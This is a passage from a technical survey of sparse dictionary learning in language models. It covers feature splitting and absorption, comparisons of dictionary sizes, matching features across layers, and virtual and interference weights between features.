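The researchers compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together: cosine similarity, conditional co-activation, correlation of strengths, PMI and Ising couplings. They took three features each from the manifolds for colors, days and temperature in Llama, and checked whether each measure was high for features from the same manifold and low for features from different ones. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation did not recover the groups.

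Cosine similarity can fail because features of the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Features that capture a manifold act as coordinate axes and can be perpendicular. Features that tile it can point in very different directions if they cover distant parts, as weekdays three apart on a circle do. Correlation can understate the relation between features that exclude each other. If two features each fire on 1 percent of tokens and never together, their correlation φ is only −0.01. If they were independent, they would fire together about 100 times in a million tokens, so the absence of joint firings is strong evidence of a relation. The Ising model can express this relation as a large negative coupling.

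However, the comparison is small. Nine features form 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are within a manifold. The researchers also used the known colors, days and temperatures to choose the features that mattered most for each manifold. This probably makes the task harder for cosine similarity than a real search would be. The search in GPT-2 and Mistral could follow a chain of neighbors around the circle, but a selection of three features may leave out most of the chain. That search did find the weekdays from directions alone, so cosine similarity can still be useful.

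The comparison also doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, because conditional co-activation, a simple ratio of counts, did about as well. Conditional co-activation is zero for features that never fire together, so its success suggests that the chosen features overlapped, as they would under dilution. A dictionary that shattered its manifolds would be a better test of what the couplings add.

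The researchers then ran the full method on a BatchTopK dictionary of 32,768 features for Llama. It recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, which they already knew about, and one they had not looked for. They interpret the new group as a scale of uncertainty in scientific writing, from precise measurements to rough ones. Because these are individual successes and not a success rate, they can't be compared directly with the earlier search, which found a few rings among thousands of clusters.

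The method is limited by features with mixed selectivity, which respond to more than one thing. If a feature helps to cover both the colors and an unrelated concept, its firings connect the two, and a method that puts each feature in exactly one group has to get one of the concepts wrong. The paper calls this kind of grouping after training an unreliable workaround, and Goodfire is developing architectures that look for manifolds directly.

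The steps that list the groups and check their dimension would still work if the tokens were replaced with code numbers. For temperature and colors, the researchers could compare a group with a manifold they had built from known values. They had no such manifold for the new group, so someone had to read the texts at different points along the shape to work out what it meant.

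## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Researchers choose the number of features before training. If a dictionary's structure came entirely from the network, a larger dictionary would keep the features of a smaller one and add more. Researchers can check whether it does by training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations.

In an early comparison, Bricken and colleagues found that as they increased the width of their dictionaries, single features gave way to families of narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a format that writes binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three, which fired on letters in base64, on digits in base64, and on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Later work gives several reasons to doubt the obvious interpretation, which is that the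 network has a tree of concepts and a larger dictionary shows its finer branches.

### Matching features across sizes

The features of two dictionaries have unrelated index numbers, so a researcher has to match them by similarity. Bricken's team compared the features' activations over a sample of text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared decoder directions instead, which is cheaper. For each feature i of the larger dictionary, they computed

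mᵢ = max over j of cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

where d′ⱼ runs over the decoder directions of the smaller dictionary. Both dictionaries write into the same activation space, so the directions need no alignment first. Where the cosine was above 0.5, it agreed well with the similarity of activations, with an R² of 0.87.

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries find canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set of features that do not break down further. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

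### New information or old information in a new form?

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If a feature lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If it raises the error, they call it a reconstruction feature, because the smaller dictionary was already reconstructing that part of the activation and the stitched dictionary now adds it twice.

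Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers used mᵢ as a shortcut. In GPT-2, features with mᵢ below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it. In Gemma, the threshold was about 0.4. The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest, because the cosines vary continuously and the researchers chose both thresholds after looking at the data.

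In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43 percent) counted as novel relative to a dictionary of 768. Most of this is not training noise, since 94 percent of features had a match above 0.7 when two dictionaries had the same size and differed only in their random starting point. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10 percent. The larger dictionary's error is 18 percent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel features alone provide about half of the improvement.

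One of the novel features fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this feature fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

Reconstruction features need to be swapped. Leask and colleagues linked features across the two dictionaries when their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. A group with one feature from the smaller dictionary and several from the larger one is a split in the original sense. Swaps almost always lowered the number of active features. Their effect on the error is unclear, because the paper reports an improvement on average in one place and generally a slight loss in another.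 The researchers could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding novel features and then swapping the rest.

### Features that combine other features

Some groups had the opposite shape, with one feature of the larger dictionary linked to several of the smaller one. A preference for sparse codes would produce this shape, but a tree of ever finer concepts would not. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time. A feature for blue squares adds no information, but it lets the dictionary represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two.

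Representing combinations of attributes also takes many features. Three attributes with ten values each need 30 features if each value has its own, or 1,000 if each combination does, so a dictionary could keep growing for a long time without representing a new attribute.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first dictionary, which had 49,152 directions and came from GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active for each direction, and it explained 55 percent of the directions' variance. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

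The decompositions often made sense to a reader. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. A language model given only the labels of the active meta-features picked the correct feature label from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

Without using labels, Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-features pointed in much the same directions as the features of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. Features of the large dictionary are therefore partly sums of directions that also appear in a small dictionary.

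This doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" from those parts. As Shi and colleagues point out, a meta-SAE uses only decoder weights and doesn't test activations or interventions. Shared directions can also arise in simpler ways. Narrow features from the same split resemble each other, so a meta-SAE can explain much of their variance with what they share. A network could also have a single unit for Einstein whose direction overlaps with "scientist" only because the two occur together, as in the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues.

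### Why a general feature falls silent

Absorption is the effect mentioned earlier, in which a general feature doesn't fire where a more specific one covers its role. To see the cause, take two perpendicular directions of length one, p for "starts with S" and c for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, the network's activation on it is p + c.

A dictionary with one feature for p and another for c needs both to reconstruct a token whose activation is p + c. But the child feature could instead point along p + c and reconstruct the token equally well alone. This reduces the number of active features from two to one. If the penalty is on summed strengths and decoder directions have length one, the penalty falls from 1 + 1 = 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The parent's encoder only has to point along p − c, which gives a response of 1 to p alone and 1 − 1 = 0 to p + c.

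Training can get there gradually. If the child takes over a share δ of the parent's contribution, the total cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. The soft absorption that Grandien and colleagues found looks like a point partway down this slope.

*A is for Absorption* confirmed the effect on synthetic data with four known features, one of which occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, a four-feature dictionary recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the dictionary absorbed the common feature into that rarer one and still recovered the other two.

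Absorption changes the label-free statistics of the pair. For a parent in 25 percent of inputs and a child in 5 percent, they are:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the parent feature | 25% | 20% |
| Probability that the parent fires, given the child | 1 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Without absorption, the statistics show a clear parent and child. With absorption, they show two features that have similar directions but never fire together, so this combination is a reason to suspect absorption. Another is a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder, which have a cosine of 0.71 for both features here. Neither sign is proof, because two halves of a split concept also have similar directions and exclude each other, and so do neighboring features that tile a manifold.

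### How common is absorption?

In real dictionaries the trace can be much fainter. *A is for Absorption* describes a Gemma 2 2B dictionary in which one feature detects words that start with S quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not fire on "short", where a separate "short" feature fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a trained classifier (a probe) uses to detect an initial S. That is about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

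The network uses that contribution. When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the score of the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After they deleted the probe's direction from the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

If the two features share only the S direction, their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.07. That is no higher than the cosine between a feature and its nearest random neighbor in this space, so the angle would not stand out. Mutual exclusion is also hard to establish for rare features. Suppose the S feature fires on 5 percent of tokens and "short" makes up 0.01 percent. In a million tokens, "short" appears 100 times, and chance predicts five joint firings. The probability of seeing none by chance is about 0.7 percent, which is too high to establish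 exclusion in a dictionary with 134 million pairs.

The researchers therefore relied on labels to measure absorption. They trained a probe for each first letter and found the dictionary features that together detected that letter. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those features activated. They counted such a token as absorbed if removing one feature affected the spelling answer far more than removing any other, and that feature's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

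Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 0.35, and it was higher for wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate probably misses many cases because it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features together. However, the researchers set its thresholds by hand and gave no estimate of false positives. The rate covers only spelling, and only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that layer the network has moved the letter information to another token. It also cannot be computed if the tokens are replaced with code numbers, because the probes depend on information about how each token begins.

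### Which pairs can an optimal dictionary keep?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives absorption and splitting from a more general rule. The paper considers an ideal dictionary that minimizes squared error plus the penalty on summed strengths, without the limits of a real encoder. At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary's features can lower the loss, and this restricts which features can coexist.

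The rule is simple for two features A and B that are sometimes both silent. Let R be the greatest strength that B reaches while A is silent, divided by B's mean strength over all tokens. The pair can be part of an optimum only if

cos(d_A, d_B) ≥ 1 − R

and the same must hold with A and B exchanged.

Suppose A stands for dogs and B for labradors. B never fires while A is silent, so R is 0 and the cosine has to be 1. The two features would have to share one direction, so an optimal dictionary cannot keep them separate. If A and B instead never fire together, and B fires at a constant strength on a fraction q of tokens, then R = 1/q. For q up to one half, 1 − R is −1 or less, so any angle is allowed. Independent features that fire rarely also satisfy the condition easily.

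Splitting and absorption are two ways to replace the forbidden pair with an allowed one. In splitting, the dictionary has a feature for each breed and no general feature for dogs. In absorption, the general feature remains but covers only dogs without a more specific feature. If at least one of two features is always active, the two cannot point in very similar directions, because merging them would then lower the training loss.

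The theory also covers the dense pairs of opposite features described earlier. For a quantity that varies along a single line, the optimum is one feature if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, and two features with opposite directions otherwise. This supports the view that such pairs represent the two ends of a line. It also fits Sun and colleagues' observation that the pairs disappeared when a dictionary could use negative strengths.

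On an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary, the paper found no violations among 3,700 active features, or about 14 million ordered pairs. But the test is easy to pass, because two perpendicular features need an R of only 1, which means the child has to reach its own mean strength once while the parent is inactive. For a feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens, that mean is only 1 percent of its typical strength, so a single weak firing without the parent is enough. This also explains how real dictionaries can contain the parents and children found by Shen and colleagues, since their method required joint firing on most tokens but not all.

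The test can fail, though. Applying the same dictionary to activations from other layers produced more violations, and violations also appeared on French and German text and on code. One feature fired rarely on the training text, apparently for French loan words, but fired very widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical feature fired.

If a hierarchy is missing from a dictionary, that is very weak evidence that the network lacks it. This kind of training tends to remove pairs such as dogs and labradors from the dictionary, whether or not the network represents both.

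### Does splitting ever stop?

In the theory's ideal case, splitting stops only when every direction in the data has its own feature. Suppose a token activates two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7. A single feature pointing along their weighted sum reconstructs the token equally well with strength √(3² + 4²) = 5, which reduces the penalty to 5. If adding features carries no penalty, the best solution gives each token its own feature, except that tokens along the same ray from the bias vector can share one, and tokens very close to the bias vector need none.

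Features can split even when the data has no fine structure. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, described in the survey by Shi and colleagues, the data came from only two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. The same study found a split in GPT-2 that looked equally arbitrary. At least ten features divided up a binary fact about word position, each firing on a small, mostly separate set of prompts with no visible theme.

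An extra feature in a larger dictionary can either represent a new concept or split one that the dictionary already covers. To model this choice, Michaud and colleagues rank the network's concepts by frequency and assume that the i-th most common occurs with probability pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α). If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and a dictionary of N features covers the N most common concepts.

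The result changes if concepts are manifolds that a dictionary can tile ever more finely. Suppose that giving a concept n features reduces its loss to n^−β. At the optimum, one more feature must bring the same gain wherever it goes. The gain for concept i is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), so nᵢ has to be proportional to i^−(1+α)/(1+β). If β is smaller than α, this falls so steeply that a few common concepts take a fixed share of the whole dictionary. The number of concepts that receive any feature then grows only as

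N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times as large covers only about 6.3 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

Nobody knows α or β for a real network, and the model leaves out absorption and overlapping directions. The nearest-neighbor cosines in Gemma Scope, described earlier, are evidence against an extreme form of tiling. If more than about 25 features were evenly spaced on a circle, neighbors would have a cosine above 0.97, but in the dictionary Michaud and colleagues checked, only dead features were that close together. Higher-dimensional shapes could still hold many features without placing them that close together.

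### Does the network need the finer distinctions?

Even a split that follows a real pattern in the activations may not affect the network's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by changing the training goal. An end-to-end dictionary is trained to preserve the network's final predictions when its output replaces the activation, rather than to reconstruct the activation itself. A second version is also trained to preserve the activations in later layers.

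"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" uses the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbor as a sign of splitting, since split features tend to have similar directions. It compares three dictionaries in layer 6 of GPT-2 that changed the model's predictions by similar amounts. The average cosine was 0.166 higher in the ordinary dictionary than in the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in a second version of the end-to-end dictionary. The ordinary dictionary also had 69 active features per token, compared with 28 in the end-to-end dictionary and 37 in the second version. This suggests that some of the ordinary dictionary's splitting reflects variation that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

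However, the cosine is an imperfect sign of splitting. Among dictionaries of the same type, features had closer neighbors in those with fewer live features, although fewer features should mean less splitting. Braun and colleagues suggest that the cosine may depend more on sparsity or on how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions. Since the three dictionaries differed in sparsity, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from splitting.

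### Training several sizes at once

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the nested Russian dolls, contains smaller dictionaries trained in the same run. Its features have a fixed order, and the first few hundred, the first few thousand and so on are each trained to reconstruct the activation without the rest. The loss adds up the errors of all these nested dictionaries.

This works against absorption when the parent is in a smaller dictionary than the child. In the example above, the smaller dictionary has no feature for "short". If the parent does not fire on that word, the smaller dictionary reconstructs none of p + c, and the squared error is 2. If the parent fires, the error is 1. Nothing prevents absorption between two features that enter at the same size.

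Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries in SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark that Shi and colleagues summarize. Growing the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features increased absorption for every type except Matryoshka. At the largest size, Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of the eight measures, although they were only average at reconstructing activations with few features.

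But the nesting in a Matryoshka dictionary assumes that the network's features form a hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on synthetic data built from 3,200 unrelated directions that all occurred equally often, so no feature was more general than another. A TopK dictionary recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, and a Matryoshka dictionary recovered 0.03 percent. A hierarchy in a Matryoshka dictionary is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy in the network, because training encourages the dictionary to form one.

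### Is any size the right one?

Small dictionaries distort features too. Suppose a dictionary has only one feature for the parent and child in the example, and it fires at a constant strength whenever the parent is present. The child is present in a fifth of those cases, so the squared error is lowest when the feature adds the average, p + 0.2c. Chanin and colleagues call this kind of merging "hedging". The feature fires on the right tokens but its direction is slightly wrong, whereas a feature affected by absorption in a larger dictionary has the right direction but misses some of its tokens.

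No single dictionary size was best in practical tests. When Leask and colleagues tried to detect known properties of text with a single feature, the effect of dictionary size varied across eight datasets. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and label scores, but most types of dictionary became worse with size at removing one concept without affecting others. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes for each task.

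A series of sizes also contains information of its own. Their GPT-2 dictionaries all used the same sparsity penalty:

| Features | Active per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the dictionary grows, the number of active features rises at first and then stays near 43 while the error keeps falling. The number should fall if growth mainly produced combined features. Combining therefore does not outweigh the addition of new features at these sizes, and the dictionaries are far from the limit of one feature per token.

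Gao and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cuts the reconstruction error by about 16 percent on GPT-2 activations, but by only about 3 percent on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. Larger dictionaries must therefore be capturing structure that the random data lacks, even if some of their features are arbitrary.

Engels and colleagues could predict how large a dictionary's error would be on a given token from the errors of dictionaries of other sizes. Most tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs badly are also difficult for a large one, so adding features may not be able to capture all of the structure that dictionaries miss.

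## What do the connections between features reveal about computation?

A single dictionary describes a network's state at one layer, but not how the network gets from that state to the next. To study that, researchers relate the features in one layer to those in later layers and to the final output. They can measure some of these relations from activations and compute others from the weights alone.

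### Do features continue into the next layer?

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction present in one layer should often still be present in the next. But researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each layer, so they have to match features across layers, as they do across dictionaries of different sizes.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features using only weights. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every feature in one layer with exactly one in another, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the partners' weights. Before matching, it corrects for scale, because activations in Gemma 2 2B get longer from layer to layer and the thresholds of its JumpReLU dictionaries rise with them. SAE Match divides each feature's encoder weights by the feature's threshold and multiplies its decoder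 weights by the same number. This leaves the reconstructions unchanged, but the length of a decoder vector now reflects the typical size of activations in its layer.

This correction improved the matches. Decoder weights alone worked about as well as all the weights together, while encoder weights alone worked badly. Match quality also depended heavily on the layer. A language model that compared the partners' descriptions found almost none with the same meaning in the first layers, and the number rose only after layer 10. The rate at which partners fire together, which can be measured without labels, followed a similar pattern but did not drop to zero. From layer 10 on, features stayed similar to their partners for about five layers.

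The dictionaries may partly explain the failure in early layers. Their L0 varies between 59 and 141 over the first five layers, but stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When Balagansky and colleagues used dictionaries with a more even L0, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

They also used the pairs to skip a layer. They encoded an activation, replaced each feature with its partner, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. However, passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well. The test is therefore good evidence that neighboring layers have similar states, but weak evidence that the individual pairs are correct.

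SAE Match assigns every feature a partner, even if the feature has no real counterpart. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, allowed for features without counterparts. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 and computed the correlation between every feature and every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. They counted a feature as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer, and as disappearing otherwise. They counted a feature as appearing if it had no such counterpart in the previous layer. A feature for the word "panic" continued through six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80 percent in later layers.

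A threshold of 0.95 is strict. Suppose a rare feature fires at a constant strength, and its counterpart in the next layer fires on all the same tokens plus 11 percent more. Their correlation is 1/√1.11, or 0.949, so the feature counts as having disappeared. If the next dictionary splits the feature into two equal halves, its correlation with each half is about 0.71. Some of the turnover could therefore be feature splitting, which depends on how each dictionary was trained. Labels also influenced the result, because the researchers chose the threshold by checking how correlated two features had to be before their GPT-3.5 descriptions seemed to mean the same thing.

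The next dictionary might also miss a feature that is still in the network. If so, the feature's direction should show up in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues looked there and found no sign of it. They suggest that the missing features may have split or merged.

Some pairs of features looked like the inputs of a logic gate. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 almost never fired unless two features in layer 1 did, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. The researchers call this an approximate AND because a true AND gate must also fire whenever both inputs do. Their approximate OR gates are incomplete too, since either input is enough to predict the later feature but other inputs might also be enough.

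The connections between features are correlations, and they only weakly predicted the effects of interventions. Deleting an earlier feature tended to change the later one more when the two were more strongly correlated. But deleting one feature at a time can miss a real cause, because a near-duplicate may keep the later feature active.

### What can a feature's output weights show?

A feature also has a direct connection to the output. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the feature's decoder direction gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, which is how much the feature directly raises or lowers that token's score per unit of strength. Researchers usually read the tokens with the highest numbers to guess what the feature does. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, started with the shape of the whole distribution instead. For output weights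 w with mean m and standard deviation s, they used s itself and

skewness = E[(w − m)³] / s³

kurtosis = E[(w − m)⁴] / s⁴

Skewness is positive when the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values lie very far from the rest. Suppose a feature's output weights over 50,000 tokens are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that ten tokens have a weight of 20. These ten raise the standard deviation only to 1.04 but the kurtosis to about 30. If the feature instead raises half of the weights by 2 and lowers the other half by 2, the standard deviation is 2.2 and the kurtosis is 1.7. These statistics can therefore distinguish a feature that promotes a few tokens from one that divides the whole vocabulary, without anyone reading the tokens.

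Bloom and Lin plotted these statistics for a dictionary on layer 8 of GPT-2 and described four kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | Shape of its output weights | Tokens it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Small spread, very high kurtosis | A few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | Spread of 0.03 to 0.07, high positive skewness | A larger set, such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
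| Partition | Large spread, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Much of the vocabulary, divided by capital letters or initial spaces |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Tokens it makes less likely, often by the same divisions |

The middle column would be the same if every token were replaced with a code number, but the right-hand column depends on reading the tokens. Bloom and Lin did not set exact boundaries between the kinds of feature or count the features in each, and they were unsure whether suppression and partition features are distinct. The statistics therefore describe tendencies and aren't yet a tested classification.

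Output weights can also be misleading about a feature's role. They leave out the feature's effects through later layers, and several layers follow layer 8. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. If a feature represents the name "Carol" because it has just appeared in the input, the feature's direction will tend to raise the score of "Carol" as well. One feature that promotes girls' names fires mostly on girls' names, so its output weights may partly reflect the input rather than the model's prediction of the next token.

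### How do two features connect?

The direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers is the virtual weight introduced earlier, Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ, where dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder direction and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder direction. In a network with three dimensions, for example, the earlier feature might have the decoder direction (1, 2, 0) and the later one the encoder direction (3, 1, −2). The virtual weight is then 1·3 + 2·1 + 0·(−2) = 5. When the earlier feature fires at strength 0.4, it adds 0.4 · 5 = 2 to the later feature's response. The later feature fires only if the sum of all such contributions exceeds its threshold.

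The weights of an attention head determine what it does to the vector it carries between tokens, so a virtual weight through that head is also a fixed number. But the network multiplies it by the head's attention weight between the two tokens, which changes with the text.

In the blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to describe features in the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers without looking at any text. For one feature, they chose a token where it fired strongly and traced the largest contributions backwards. The current token contributed through features whose encoder weights respond to semicolons. Earlier tokens contributed through features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and its strongest examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this.

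Six of the case studies also followed a stricter rule of not looking at which features in the lowest layer were active on a given text. Most of those features stand for a single token, so a list of the active ones nearly reveals the text. Even this stricter version relies on someone recognizing the tokens, but it shows that the weights contain enough information to describe at least some features, although a handful of case studies can't show how many.

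The same study used weights to examine how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Several transcoder features in layer 10 respond to years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years after it. The encoder weights show which years activate a feature, and the decoder weights show which years it promotes. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did the task better than the same number of the network's own neurons. Adding the 24th feature made the transcoder's performance much worse, because that feature raised the scores of all the years about equally.

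Connections also limit what a feature can compute in one step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give an example from addition. Suppose a later feature receives one contribution g from the first number and another contribution h from the second. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature fires when the contributions from the features for two numbers add up to more than a threshold. If it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums use the same four contributions and so can't both fall below the threshold. A feature that detects every sum of 5 and nothing else therefore can't be built directly from features for the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

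Ameisen and colleagues found such steps in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The interventions support the general pathway better than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

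### Why do unrelated features have large weights between them?

Anyone with the weights can compute every virtual weight, but the largest ones don't reliably show which connections the network uses. Superposition gives nearly every pair of features some overlap, and with enough pairs, some of the accidental overlaps are large.

Virtual weights between random directions of length one would have the same standard deviation as the cosines discussed earlier, about 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B. If an earlier feature connects to a million later ones, the largest accidental weight is around 0.1, and a real connection with a weight of 0.05 would rank below about 8,000 accidental ones. Training could in principle remove harmful overlaps, but there is little pressure to remove an overlap between features that never fire together. For example, a large weight from a feature for Finnish poetry to one for tax law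 has no effect if no text activates both.

Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game. A few led to clearly related features, including one for ultimate frisbee, but many led to features with no obvious relation to games. Researchers at Anthropic call connections like these interference weights.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which connections are accidental. So in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to imitate larger ones whose true connections they knew. One network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its virtual weights contained both true and accidental connections, and their sizes overlapped. A cutoff based on size would therefore either keep some accidental connections or discard some true ones.

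A natural correction is to consider whether the two features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). If aᵢ is the earlier feature's strength and aⱼ the later one's, it is

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

where E is an average over all tokens. The fraction is the earlier feature's average strength, with more weight on tokens where the later feature fires strongly. A simpler version counts all tokens where the later feature fires equally, but weak firings are often less specific. If the features never fire together, the fraction is zero and so is the TWERA, however large the virtual weight.

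Suppose the later feature always fires at the same strength, and three earlier features connect to it:

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Average strength when the later feature fires | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires with the later feature | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires at strength 3 on half of its tokens | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Fires at strength 10 on every token | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

TWERA removes the large accidental connection, but it ranks a more specific connection below a tiny weight from a feature that is always on. Conditional probability has the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so TWERA changes the ranking by much more than removing interference would. It also underrates inhibitory connections. If an earlier feature reliably switches a later one off, the two rarely fire together, so the connection gets a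 TWERA near zero even though it is important.

For the game feature, sorting by TWERA still gave a more sensible list. The frisbee feature stayed near the top and many unrelated features disappeared. Another remedy is to study only features that are active in one narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that fired on addition problems, they could make sense of most of the remaining connections. This works because features from the same domain can fire together, but someone has to choose the domain first, so the analysis again depends on meaning.

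### How many connections does a small model need?

TWERA uses co-activation as a stand-in for whether a connection changes the model's predictions and improves them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured both effects in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and wrote out every virtual weight. Because the model has no normalization step, the rewritten version reproduces its predictions exactly.

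The model has 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions and four attention heads, which gives the following numbers of connections:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to output | 16.8 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to output, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
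| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 104.9 million |

The connections between features have about 331 million weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters. These weights can't vary independently, because they are all products of much smaller matrices that pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions.

One weight is a clear example of interference. When the model reads the token "IN" near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct virtual weight from that token promotes the ending "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes it worse. Counting which tokens follow which is enough to show this, and the count would work just as well if code numbers replaced the tokens. The connection also runs directly from a token to an output, so a badly trained dictionary can't explain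 the interference.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

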